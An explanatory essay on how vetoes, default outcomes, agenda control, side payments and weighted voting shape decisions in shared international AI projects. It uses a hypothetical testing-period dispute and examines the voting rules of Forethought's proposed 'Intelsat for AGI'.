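# Veto rights and decision authority in shared AI development

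## What it means to decide, block and override in a shared AI project

Shared AI development means that two or more states or firms pool money, computing power, staff or data to build an AI system together. The usual motive is cost, since training a large model requires a large upfront expense regardless of how many people later use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) roughly projects that the cost of the most expensive single training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the cluster of chips behind it from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. It estimates that the United States holds about 75% of the world's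 AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A middle-sized country can buy access to American or Chinese models instead, but the seller can restrict the service or cut it off.

When a country builds a model with partners, the partners may want to do something with the model that the country opposes, or refuse something the country wants. So every such project needs a rule for who decides and who can stop the others.

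A frontier model is one at or near the current state of the art, though some laws instead define the term by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

Partnerships differ in who takes part, and so in who can enforce a promise. When states join with states, as Abecassis and colleagues propose for countries with strong research but too few chips to work alone, no court can readily force a member to keep its word. A state that joins with a firm can also change the laws that govern the firm. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines a US-led project that includes allied governments and private companies. In Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop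 AGI should look like* (2026), nine founding states would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Two firms can sign a contract that courts will enforce. The best-known case is Microsoft and OpenAI, whose amended terms, as summarised by Microsoft (2026), give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

### A project with three partners

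A hypothetical project makes the terms easier to define. State A hosts the data centres, State B is home to the companies that make the equipment that chip factories depend on, and Firm C employs the researchers and trains the model. The model is now finished, and the three must agree on how many months to test it before deployment.

| Partner | What it brings | Months of testing it wants |
|---|---|---|
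| Firm C | Researchers, training | 1 |
| State A | Data centres | 3 |
| State B | Chip-making equipment | 8 |

The further a test period is from a partner's own figure, in either direction, the less that partner likes it. B would rather have three months than one, and C would rather have three than eight. C might lose sales with every month of delay, while B might earn little from an early launch and suffer from a bad one, but the example doesn't depend on these motives.

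### Deciding, blocking, overriding, leaving

Decision authority is the right to choose what the shared project does. If the agreement gives C that right over testing, C picks one month and that choice is final.

A veto is the power to stop a decision without the power to make one. If B holds a veto, it can refuse C's proposal of one month but cannot replace it with eight. Montesquieu drew this distinction in 1748 in *The Spirit of the Laws*, under the heading *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*. The "power of resolving" covers making a rule and amending someone else's. The "power of rejecting" is only "the right of annulling a resolution taken by another", and Montesquieu's example is the tribunes of ancient Rome. A partner with only the power of rejecting may also approve a decision, but its approval just means that it will not use its veto this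 time. On this account, a right to rewrite C's proposal would count as decision authority, whatever the contract called it.

A strong veto can give its holder far less control than people often assume. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices*, illustrates this with the International Monetary Fund, whose voting rules guarantee the United States a veto over certain important decisions. A member in that position has complete power to prevent action but is not a dictator, because it may have little power to initiate action.

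The effect of B's refusal depends on the default, which is what happens if the partners agree on nothing. Economists also call this the reversion point. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public budgets, where the default is the amount spent if voters reject the proposal. It might be zero or last year's sum. The law generally sets this amount beforehand, and the officials who write the proposal cannot change it.

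Every partner in the three-partner project could have the same veto, in the same words, but its effect would depend on the default. If the model stays in the laboratory by default, B can hold up deployment for as long as it refuses consent. If C may instead deploy on its own schedule until the partners agree otherwise, B needs consent for a longer test, and C can block it by refusing.

Political scientists call a party a veto player if its consent is needed to change the default. George Tsebelis set out this definition in 1995 in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, which compares political systems by their capacity to change policy. A veto player can be one person, such as a president, or a body that decides its position by majority vote, such as a chamber of parliament.

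An override is the power to make a decision stand despite another party's refusal. In the United States, the president can veto a bill, and two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress can enact it anyway. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, examined the combinations of votes that can produce an American law and calculated that the override contributes about 0.066 of the total. The calculation weights every combination equally, so it describes the rules and does not predict how presidents and legislators actually behave. In the three-partner project, a clause letting any two partners override the third would allow A and C to settle on a figure over B's objection.

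B can also leave. A partner that leaves gives up its say and can withdraw only what it can take with it, so leaving is neither a veto nor an override. If the chips made with B's equipment are already in A's data centres, the model may still be released after one month, without B having any say. If C leaves with the only copy of the weights, A and B have nothing to deploy. The strength of a threat to leave therefore depends on what the partner can take, which the text of the agreement will not show.

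A right to be consulted is not on any of these lists. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) compares nuclear non-proliferation, the review boards that approve research on human subjects, and export controls. It concludes that recommendations and voluntary guidelines "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors". Three regimes are weak evidence for "consistently", but the point holds by definition, since a partner that can only advise has no authority over the decision.

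### Vetoes on paper and vetoes in hand

Some vetoes exist because a text creates them. One example is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to restrain AI development. A technical body would set limits day to day, overseen by an Executive Council made up at first of just the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, while the council's own initiatives would need both to agree. Certain changes would lapse after an initial period unless the council approved them.

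Other vetoes come from controlling something the partners need. Scott Gehlbach's textbook chapter *Veto Players* makes a similar distinction in domestic politics between vetoes that a constitution grants and vetoes that arise in the political process, as when a party joins a coalition and the government comes to depend on it. In an AI project, this second kind of veto comes from controlling chips, the equipment to make them, the weights, the data centres, or the law that governs any of these.

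State A has the clearest authority over the project because it is the host state. Its law and territory cover the project's company, chips or data centres, so it can in principle order the machines off. But *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, warns that a government with a legal claim over a data centre does not necessarily control it. Control also depends on the state's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The company running the machines on A's territory may, for example, be a foreign cloud provider.

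State B is modelled on the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the world's only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and exporting them requires a Dutch licence. On paper, that gives the Dutch government a veto over anyone's plans for new chips. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, doubts that the Dutch can use it freely. They acted under American pressure when they withdrew the licence for the best machines bound for China in 2019 and when they restricted more equipment in 2023. The light source in every machine comes from San Diego, and a US regulation, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, extends American export controls to foreign goods that rely on American technology. By this account, a state that need not belong to the project partly controls B's veto.

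Export law can also apply to a finished model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government used it in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of the company's models.

A written veto covers the decisions listed in the text and works as long as the other partners honour it. A veto by possession isn't limited to listed decisions, so B can hold back equipment in a dispute over the length of testing or its share of the profits. This veto is slow, because the chips already installed keep running and B's refusal mostly hinders the next model. It also weakens with use. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that each blunt restriction on chip equipment pushes China to make its own and shortens the time in which Western machines remain indispensable.

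Designers of shared projects sometimes try to back a written agreement with physical control of the model. Forethought's plan would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding states, if that proves technically feasible, so that nobody could unlock them without the cooperation of two-thirds of those states. Forethought's stated worry is that the United States might otherwise seize the data centres once the project succeeded.

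### What there is to decide

A veto has to apply to a specific action. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* observes that non-proliferation rules restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry, and that export controls restrict transfers but not publication. In an AI project, the comparable actions that a veto could stop come in roughly this order.

1. Starting a training run. Belfield expects that a duty to notify the government could grow into a requirement for approval in advance, of the kind that regulators already demand for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A refusal is cheapest here, before the partners have spent the money.

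2. Setting the model's rules of behaviour. Developers write down what the model should do and refuse to do, in a document often called a model spec or constitution, and train the model towards it. Forethought would have the partners rule out, for example, a model loyal to any single country or person.

3. Release of the weights. The partners can publish them, license them to members, or keep them in one place and offer only a service. Abecassis and colleagues leave this choice to the founding members. Publication is the one step on the list that nobody can take back. Once copies are in circulation, later decisions about uses or shutdown have no grip on them.

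4. Deployment, which means putting the model into service. Belfield describes "release gates", at which a regulator reads the results of independent tests and then authorises the model or requires more tests, more safeguards or further training. The quarrel over one, three or eight months belongs here.

5. Permitted uses. Partners who agree to deploy may still disagree about what for. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, as reported in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

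6. Shutdown, for a time or for good. Forethought would fit the project's data centres with kill switches to which the leaders of every founding state had access.

The effect of a veto over shutdown depends on whether stopping the model or running it requires unanimous agreement. If all three partners must agree to stop it, any one of them can keep it running. If all three must agree to keep it running, any one of them can shut it down. Leech, following Coleman, illustrates the second rule with a fire alarm, which anyone in a building can raise. Each person therefore has full power to start the action and almost none to prevent it. The drawback is false alarms. B, which wants eight months of testing, would presumably ask for the second rule, and C for the first.

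## How a veto shapes what gets decided

The outcomes a veto rules out depend on the default and on how far apart the partners' positions are. In the three-partner project, working this out takes little more than subtraction.

### The changes every partner would accept

Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* centres on the winset, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the default. If the winset is empty, the default stands. If it is small, the partners can make only small changes, and they may keep the default when a change isn't worth the trouble of renegotiating.

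Suppose that Firm C wants one month of testing, State A wants three and State B wants eight. Each holds a veto, and their contract prescribes six months unless they all agree otherwise. C and A would prefer a shorter test and B a longer one, so six months stands even though no partner wanted it. Any other default from one month to eight would also stand, because B would veto a shorter test and C would veto a longer one.

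If the default falls outside that range, the partners can agree to change it. A default of 12 months is four months from B's ideal, so B prefers any test between four and 12 months to the default. A and C do too, so the winset runs from four to 12. A default of zero, meaning immediate deployment, is one month from C's ideal, so C vetoes any test longer than about two months, although A and B both want a longer one.

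Adding a veto player never enlarges the winset, because a change must still satisfy all the existing veto players as well as the new one. Moving the veto players further apart along the same line never enlarges it either. Suppose State D joins the project with a veto and wants ten months. With a default of 12 months, D accepts only periods between eight and 12, so the winset no longer includes periods from four to eight months. The range of defaults that nobody can change also grows, from one to eight months to one to ten. The effect would have been the same if B had changed its preference from eight months to ten.

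A's veto, by contrast, has no effect here, because A's figure lies between C's and B's, and so A also gains from any change that both of them prefer to the default. Tsebelis calls such a veto "absorbed". A host state might bargain hard for a veto over testing and find that it never changes a result. A's veto could still matter on a question where A holds an extreme position, such as who may use its data centres.

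A partner that decides by majority vote, such as a parliament or company board, can be easier to move from the default than a single person. When several issues are open at once, different majorities can form around different packages, including some that are further from the body's centre of opinion than the default is. Tsebelis therefore expects more change where veto players disagree internally. If B's parliament is split over both testing and export policy, C and A have more packages to try.

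### Who writes the proposal

With a default of 12 months, the winset contains everything from four to 12 months, and the theory so far doesn't predict which option will be chosen. Romer and Rosenthal's model addresses this by adding an agenda-setter, the party that makes a proposal the others can only accept or refuse. In their version, officials who want the largest possible budget propose one figure to the voters. The voters cannot choose a more moderate figure, because nobody else may propose one.

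If C writes the proposal, it proposes a test of slightly more than four months, the shortest that B will still prefer to 12. If B writes the proposal, it proposes eight months and gets them, since A and C both prefer eight to 12. The vetoes, the default and the partners' wishes are the same in both cases. The table gives the resulting test period for several defaults, rounded to the nearest month.

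| Consent needed | Default | C proposes | A proposes | B proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All three | 15 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Any two | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The row for 15 months illustrates Romer and Rosenthal's main result that the setter gains more as the default gets worse for those who must respond. A default of 15 months is seven months from B's ideal, so B will accept anything above one month, and C gets almost exactly what it wants. B, the cautious partner, might well have asked for a long default as a safeguard, but it works against B when C writes the proposals.

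Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. Standard cost-benefit analysis would lead to the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition, provided the new one was worth building.

The clause "No deployment without everyone's consent" is an extreme default of this kind. If B would rather deploy after one month than never, C can propose deploying after one month and B will accept. The clause protects B only if B would prefer no deployment to a hasty one, or if someone other than C can make proposals.

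Romer and Rosenthal show that most voters may be better off when officials can levy some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. The equivalent in the AI project is a clause that lets C deploy after six months without anyone's consent. B gives up part of its veto under this clause, but it can now refuse C's offer of one month and get six, which is much closer to the eight it wants.

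Budgets raise the same problem. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, the US Congress was considering bills that would have made agencies justify each federal programme's spending from zero at least every five years. They warned that this could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain, because Congress might approve an inflated request rather than let a vital programme lapse. If a joint AI project's funding expires every year, whoever drafts its budget has a similar advantage, at least while the partners are unwilling to let the project end.

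The last row of the table removes the vetoes and lets any two partners decide. The default is six months. If C proposes one month, A votes for it because A wants three months, which is closer to one than to six, and B is outvoted. If A proposes three months, C supports it. If B makes the proposal, B can do no better than keep the six-month default.

So C has two ways to cut testing from six months to one. It can persuade the partners to give up unanimity, or it can leave every veto in place and negotiate a default of 15 months instead of six. Both give the same result, provided C writes the proposal. A negotiator who fights only for the veto may lose on the default and the right to propose, which can matter just as much.

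### What the proposer has to know

The table is based on a proposer who knows what the others want and thinks ahead. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller, 2017) compares such strategic players with "sincere" ones, who propose what they like best. With a default of 12 months, a sincere C proposes one month. B refuses because one month is further than 12 from B's preferred eight, and all three end up with 12 months when they could have agreed on any period between four and 12. A strategic C offers slightly over four months, B accepts, and nobody uses a veto. A project's history may therefore contain no vetoes even though the right to veto shaped every decision.

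The proposer's advantage also depends on B being unable to bind itself. Miller allows for a veto holder that can credibly announce in advance which proposals it will refuse. If B could commit to refusing anything under eight months, C would offer eight, because C still prefers that to 12. A government might commit itself by writing the minimum into domestic law before negotiations begin, which would be more convincing than a minister's statement at a press conference.

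Combining provisions into a package also favours the proposer. An American president must accept or reject a bill as a whole, so Congress can combine a provision the president dislikes with one the president badly wants. C could likewise combine a one-month test, which B dislikes, with access to the model, which B wants. B would do better with what Miller calls an item veto, which lets its holder strike out parts of a proposal and approve the rest.

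### Evidence from governments and laboratories

*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis, 1999) tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. The veto players were the parties in each government. As predicted, governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws. Governments produced more laws the longer they were in office and the further they were ideologically from the previous government.

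The sample was small, at 75 laws or about five per country over the whole period, according to Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They also point out that when Tsebelis separated the governments by type, the effect remained statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets, coalitions in which every party is needed for a parliamentary majority.

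For their own, much larger test, they went through more than 1,000 country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, along with OECD surveys, and recorded about 5,600 social, labour, economic and tax policy reforms in 13 West European countries over roughly 20 years. Across all governments, the distance between the coalition's most extreme parties made no detectable difference to the number of reforms, but there were about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank.

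In minimal winning cabinets, however, the theory held up. Moving from a very united cabinet to a very divided one (from the 5th to the 95th percentile of ideological distance) meant about 5.6 fewer reforms a year, or about 32% of the average of 17.7 across all governments.

The difference between types of cabinet makes sense if a party has a veto only when the others cannot do without it. In an oversized coalition, the remaining parties still have a majority after one leaves. A minority government, however, needs votes from parties outside the cabinet. For AI projects, this suggests counting the partners whose refusal would stop the work, who may be fewer than the signatories or may include someone who never signed. The analogy is limited because parties in a cabinet share a state, a court system and an electoral calendar, while partners in an AI project may share none of these. The study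 also counts reforms without measuring their size.

Treaty negotiations are closer to the case of several states building AI together. König and Finke (2007) examined the European Union's attempt to reform its treaties after ten countries joined in May 2004. All 25 governments had a veto, and the existing Treaty of Nice would stay in force if they failed to agree. They agreed on a modest text that kept as many of the old provisions as it changed, but French and Dutch voters, who also had to approve it, rejected it. The episode fits the prediction that many veto players allow only small changes, though a single case cannot test the theory. It also shows how governments can misjudge a veto player that does not take part in the negotiations.

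In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the veto and keep everything else the same. The experiments started from a theory of committees in which some members hold a veto and others have only a vote. *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) showed that, in equilibrium, the members without a veto earn nothing. They cannot do without the veto member, who needs only some of their votes and can choose whose, so they underbid each other.

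*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports an experiment comparing committees that had a veto member with committees that had none. Sung's *Dissertation abstract* (2007) describes a design in which the money to be divided shrank whenever a proposal failed, by 50% in urgent committees and by 5% in the others.

Committees with a veto member took longer to decide and so lost more of the money. Proposals from veto members also got less support than those from other members. Members without a veto on these committees would settle for less than members of committees where no one had a veto, while veto members held out for more. The members without a veto favoured each other when proposing and voting, but did not end up with larger shares.

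The veto was most valuable to a member who also made the proposal. Sung concludes that limiting veto members' right to propose, for instance by not letting them chair the committee, would greatly reduce their power. C likewise did best in the testing example when it had both a veto and the right to propose. But the participants were dividing money, which everyone wants more of, and only one member of each committee had a veto. The experiment is therefore most relevant to projects in which one partner can block and the others can't, such as a host state working with several smaller investors. Where every partner has a veto, nobody can play the others off against each other in this way.

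### Paying for consent

One objection is that partners can pay each other to change the default, even when each has a veto. Suppose the default is a six-month test and A, B and C all have a veto. Each month of delay costs C $10 million, and each month cut from the test costs B the equivalent of $4 million. Cutting the test to three months gains C $30 million, costs B $12 million, and suits A, whose ideal is three months. If C pays B $20 million, all three are better off with the shorter test and have reason to agree to it.

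The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If bargaining is free and promises are reliable, parties will reach the arrangement with the greatest total value, whoever held the rights at the start. On this view, B's veto determines who pays but not how long the test lasts. B receives at least $12 million for agreeing to three months, whereas A and C could impose the shorter test without paying if B had no veto.

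Partners can also trade across issues. B might accept a shorter test in return for early access to the model or more say over how it may be used. Such trades work best when each partner cares most about a different question. If they care equally about both, linking the questions may not help. *Decision Making in Political Systems* includes a two-issue example in which three veto players still cannot agree on any change.

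Coase's conditions are hard to meet, though, first because of private information. Suppose the default is again 12 months and C does not know whether B's ideal is eight months or ten. If it is eight, B will accept anything above four. If it is ten, B will accept nothing below eight. C offers just over four. B, whose ideal is eight, refuses in order to look like the stricter type, and gets its ideal when C then offers eight. C would have liked to make its first offer final, but B can guess that another will follow.

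*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) models this situation with a proposer who cannot commit to its future offers and a veto player whose ideal the proposer does not know. When both are patient, the veto player's private information can wipe out most of the proposer's advantage. The paper's main result, however, is that under some conditions the proposer can still do as well as if it could commit. B may therefore benefit from keeping its ideal secret, but it cannot count on doing so.

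Bluffing is also risky, because each refusal takes time and C may decide to wait as well. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang, 2024) uses repeated veto bargaining with private information to explain brinkmanship, where parties knowingly risk a breakdown to get better terms. In an AI project, a breakdown could leave chips idle for months or let a competitor get ahead, which would also hurt the partner that overstated its position.

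A second difficulty is that partners can hold out for payment, and this problem grows with the number of partners. Suppose nine partners each have a veto, and a change would bring one of them $30 million at no cost to the other eight. If each of the eight asks $5 million for its consent, the total is $40 million and the deal fails. None of the eight is being especially greedy, since each asks for a sixth of the gain, which the ninth partner could afford if the others asked for little.

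A bargain also depends on each side trusting the other to keep it. If C promises B a share of future revenue in return for a shorter test, B can no longer veto that release by the time the money is due, and there may be no court that will enforce the promise. If B insisted on payment first, C would have to trust B not to take the money and refuse anyway. These problems get worse once partners have made investments they cannot recover, because the others then lose more from a refusal.

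Even reliable payments may have to be large. In *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, Anesi and Bowen model a committee that repeatedly chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative, much like the choice between releasing a new model and keeping the old one. If members cannot redistribute the gains, the committee generally makes inefficient choices. If they can redistribute even a little, the committee can experiment as much as it should under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. When some members have vetoes, more redistribution is needed. This supports Coase in that payments help, but it also means that a project with vetoes needs a bigger budget for payments. A government that objects to a military use on principle will not drop its objection for any payment.

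### How many partners should have to agree

If the partners cannot rely on bargaining to undo the effects of a veto, they have to decide how widely to grant vetoes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic analysis in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They weigh two burdens that a member expects from a voting rule. The first is the harm from decisions made against its wishes, which falls as the rule requires more consents and reaches zero at unanimity, because the member can then block any decision. The second is the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rises with every consent required, and steeply near unanimity, where nearly every hold-out must be persuaded.

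Under a k-of-n rule, any k of the n partners can approve a decision. Buchanan and Tullock advise choosing the k that minimizes the expected harm from being outvoted plus the cost of reaching agreement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are nine partners, the expected harm is 10 × (9 − k) million dollars, and the cost of reaching agreement is k² million. A 5-of-9 rule then has the lowest total, 40 + 25 = $65 million, compared with 0 + 81 = $81 million for unanimity. If the decisions are more dangerous and the expected harm rises to 16 × (9 − k) million, the cheapest rule becomes 8-of-9, at 16 + 64 = $80 million.

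Simple majority has no special status in this reasoning, and a project has no reason to use one voting rule for every decision. Publishing the model weights is irreversible and may badly harm a partner that voted against it, so a rule at or near unanimity makes sense. Extending a routine service to a new group of customers does less damage if it goes wrong, and the partners will make that kind of decision often. Collecting nine signatures each time would take a lot of time and effort.

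Letting only one partner make proposals is another way to reduce negotiation. Romer and Rosenthal remark that controlled agendas, like dictators, seem to minimize the time and effort of deciding. But the other partners may get worse terms as a result, as B did when C wrote the proposals.

The weak point in Buchanan and Tullock's calculation is the claim that unanimity reduces the harm from others' decisions to zero. A partner with a veto can block changes that would hurt it, but it can still be hurt by a default that the others refuse to change, such as a flawed model that keeps running until everyone agrees to stop it. Tsebelis deliberately takes no position on whether stability is good, because people's views on that depend on whether they like the existing policy.

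## Votes and voting power in proposed international AI projects

A k-of-n rule gives every partner one vote. That may suit partners that contribute about the same, but a partner that pays for half the chips will probably want more votes than the rest. Under weighted voting, each partner has its own number of votes, called its weight, and a proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a set total, called the quota.

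A member's share of the votes can be very different from its influence on the result. Governments may still be tempted to bargain over voting weights first, because weights are easy to compare.

### Votes and voting power

Suppose three states build a model together and hold 52, 24 and 24 votes. *Voting Power* sets out the standard way to analyse such a rule, which is to treat it as a simple game. The analyst lists the decision makers and works out which groups of them can pass a proposal.

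Under a simple majority rule, the first state can pass anything alone. The other two have 48 votes between them, almost half of the total, but cannot influence any result. The first state therefore has all the voting power.

If the quota is two-thirds, the first state needs one of the others. Three groups can then pass a proposal.

| In favour | Votes | Whose refusal would defeat the proposal |
|---|---|---|
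| First and second states | 76 | Either one's |
| First and third states | 76 | Either one's |
| All three | 100 | Only the first state's |

The Banzhaf index counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the proposal would fail if that member alone changed its vote to no. The first state is critical three times and the others once each, so they have 60%, 20% and 20% of the voting power. The main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index, counts how often each member completes a winning group when members join one at a time, across every possible order. Here it gives 67%, 17% and 17%.

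The first state has a veto under this rule. Neither of the others has one, but together they can block a decision, because the first state's 52 votes fall short of two-thirds. Raising the quota to 85% would give each of them a veto too, and each of the three states would then have a third of the voting power. A large member that asks for a high quota to protect its own veto may therefore give every other member a veto as well.

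### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's January 2026 proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", contains an unusually specific voting rule for a project that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The plan is named after Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

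The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Votes depend on equity, which the plan divides as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders, together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, together | 10% |
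| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

A country can be in good standing without joining, as long as it keeps to the project's limit on training and does not attack a member, for instance by hacking. These countries share half of the 10% equally and the other half according to population.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States decides them alone. Major decisions include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the basic rules for its behaviour. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

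The United States can veto any major decision because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. Any four founders can also block one, since only five would remain in favour. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, four of them could stop the release of a model with a combined 7.5% of the votes.

The nine founders together have 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need for a major decision. If all the other holders refuse, the decision requires every founder's support, including those with less than 2% each. If the later buyers support the United States, however, they and the United States together have 75%, and only five other founders need to agree.

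The table uses the Banzhaf index to compare voting power in major decisions with and without the founders' test. The calculation assumes that all equity carries votes, that the eight smaller founders have equal stakes, and that the countries in good standing vote as one bloc and the later buyers as another.

| Holder | Share of votes | Power with the two-thirds vote only | Power with the founders' test added |
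|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 21% |
| Each smaller founder | 1.9% | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Later buyers | 23% | 21% | 7% |

The founders' test cuts the American share of voting power by more than half and gives each smaller founder a share of voting power more than four times its share of the votes. The US veto is equally strong with or without the test. The United States loses power because it can no longer pass its own proposals with the buyers' votes alone.

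### Equity without votes

Forethought also wrote the plan as a draft treaty, in which major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. The draft omits the founders' test, perhaps by oversight, since it is meant as a fuller version of the same plan.

In both the main proposal and the draft treaty, companies can buy equity from the 23% but get no votes for it. If companies buy all 23% and the treaty counts only equity that carries votes, the total falls from 100 to 77, and the United States has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is more than the required two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then deploy a model, publish its weights or amend the treaty without any other country's support. Under the main proposal, it would still need the support of five other founders.

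The United States would reach the two-thirds quota once 22% of the equity carries no votes, because its 52% is two-thirds of the remaining 78%. Companies therefore wouldn't have to buy the whole 23%. The project would sell that share in stages, so nobody would own most of it at the start. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and offers non-members only benefits such as profits and access to models. In that case, the United States would reach two-thirds with 12% of the equity owned by companies or unsold.

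The treaty could instead count votes as a fraction of all the equity, so that a share without a vote has the same effect as a vote against. The quota would then be much harder to reach. The table shows the possibilities under the two-thirds vote alone, assuming that companies own the 23% in every row but the first.

| Equity that carries no votes | How the treaty treats it | US share of the vote | What a major decision needs |
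|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52% | The US and another 14.7 points |
| Companies' 23% | Leaves it out of the total | 67.5% | The US alone |
| Companies' 23% and good-standing 10% | Leaves it out of the total | 77.6% | The US alone |
| Companies' 23% | Keeps it in the total | 52% | The US and 14.7 of the other 25 points |
| Companies' 23% and good-standing 10% | Keeps it in the total | 52% | All nine founders |

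A major decision could require the consent of one state or of nine, depending on how the treaty defines "vote share". Forethought expects many of its specifics to be wrong, and this ambiguity would be easy to fix by adding the founders' test to the treaty and defining the total used to calculate vote share.

The list of major decisions is a harder problem, because the United States would control everything not on it. The draft lists the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the model spec, deployment, release of the weights and amendments to the treaty. It omits starting a training run, choosing the permitted uses of a deployed model and shutting a model down. The allies would have some indirect say over training, because the project's safety policy would need a supermajority.

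Members also promise not to train models above a certain size outside the project without its approval. Granting that approval isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently permit a large training run by an American company and refuse one in Britain.

### What the indices leave out

The Banzhaf index treats members as voting independently, but allies often coordinate. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. Suppose that the eight smaller founders always vote together. Under the full rule, with all equity voting, a proposal needs the support of both the United States and the eight, and their combined 67% of the votes is enough to pass it. The United States and the group of eight therefore each have half of the voting power. The buyers and the countries in good standing have none, although they hold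 a third of the votes.

Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley–Shubik index in 1977 to account for such groups, known as a priori unions. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) adapts the Felsenthal index in a similar way and applies the result to the IMF. It also cautions that no single index suits every decision process.

A more basic criticism is that the indices wrongly assume every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tests this assumption on American and European elections and rejects it. If voters tossed coins, someone in a district four times as large would have half the chance of casting the deciding vote. In the data, the chance was closer to a quarter. The indices therefore exaggerate the power of voters in large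 districts, and the paper concludes that giving districts votes in proportion to their population is basically fair.

That finding is about large electorates, so it doesn't show how nine governments should divide their votes. But governments don't vote at random either. According to *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023), the Banzhaf index gives a member's chance of casting the deciding vote if members decide independently, while the Shapley–Shubik index gives that chance if they share a common tendency to vote yes or no. In an AI project, governments that read the same safety tests may well lean the same way, which would make the Shapley–Shubik index more suitable.

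There is an argument for using the Banzhaf index instead of the Shapley–Shubik index when one member is much larger than the rest. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) uses the Banzhaf index for the IMF, citing Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index underestimates the largest member's influence in bodies with a few big members and many small ones.

The indices also have some experimental support. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, participants with blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms designed to remove most sources of influence other than trading votes. Two standard indices matched the power of the blocks, while simple vote shares did not.

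Voting power indices don't measure the other sources of influence that members of an AI project would have, such as chips, the model weights or the right to write proposals. The indices are better for comparing two treaty drafts than for predicting who will win a vote.

### How existing organisations vote

According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), about 45% of international organisations after the Second World War used majority voting with equal votes, 35% used unanimity and 20% weighted their votes. Organisations usually apply their strictest voting rules to decisions about money, security and changes to the founding treaty.

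Intelsat is the closest precedent for a US-led project. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, with votes based on expected use of the satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the founders estimated usage from international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls. Including domestic calls helped the United States, which had traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. It started with 60.1% of the votes, and the agreements guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined.

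Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay a launch for 60 days but could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States. Members made most decisions unanimously, though the voting rule may have shaped what they agreed to.

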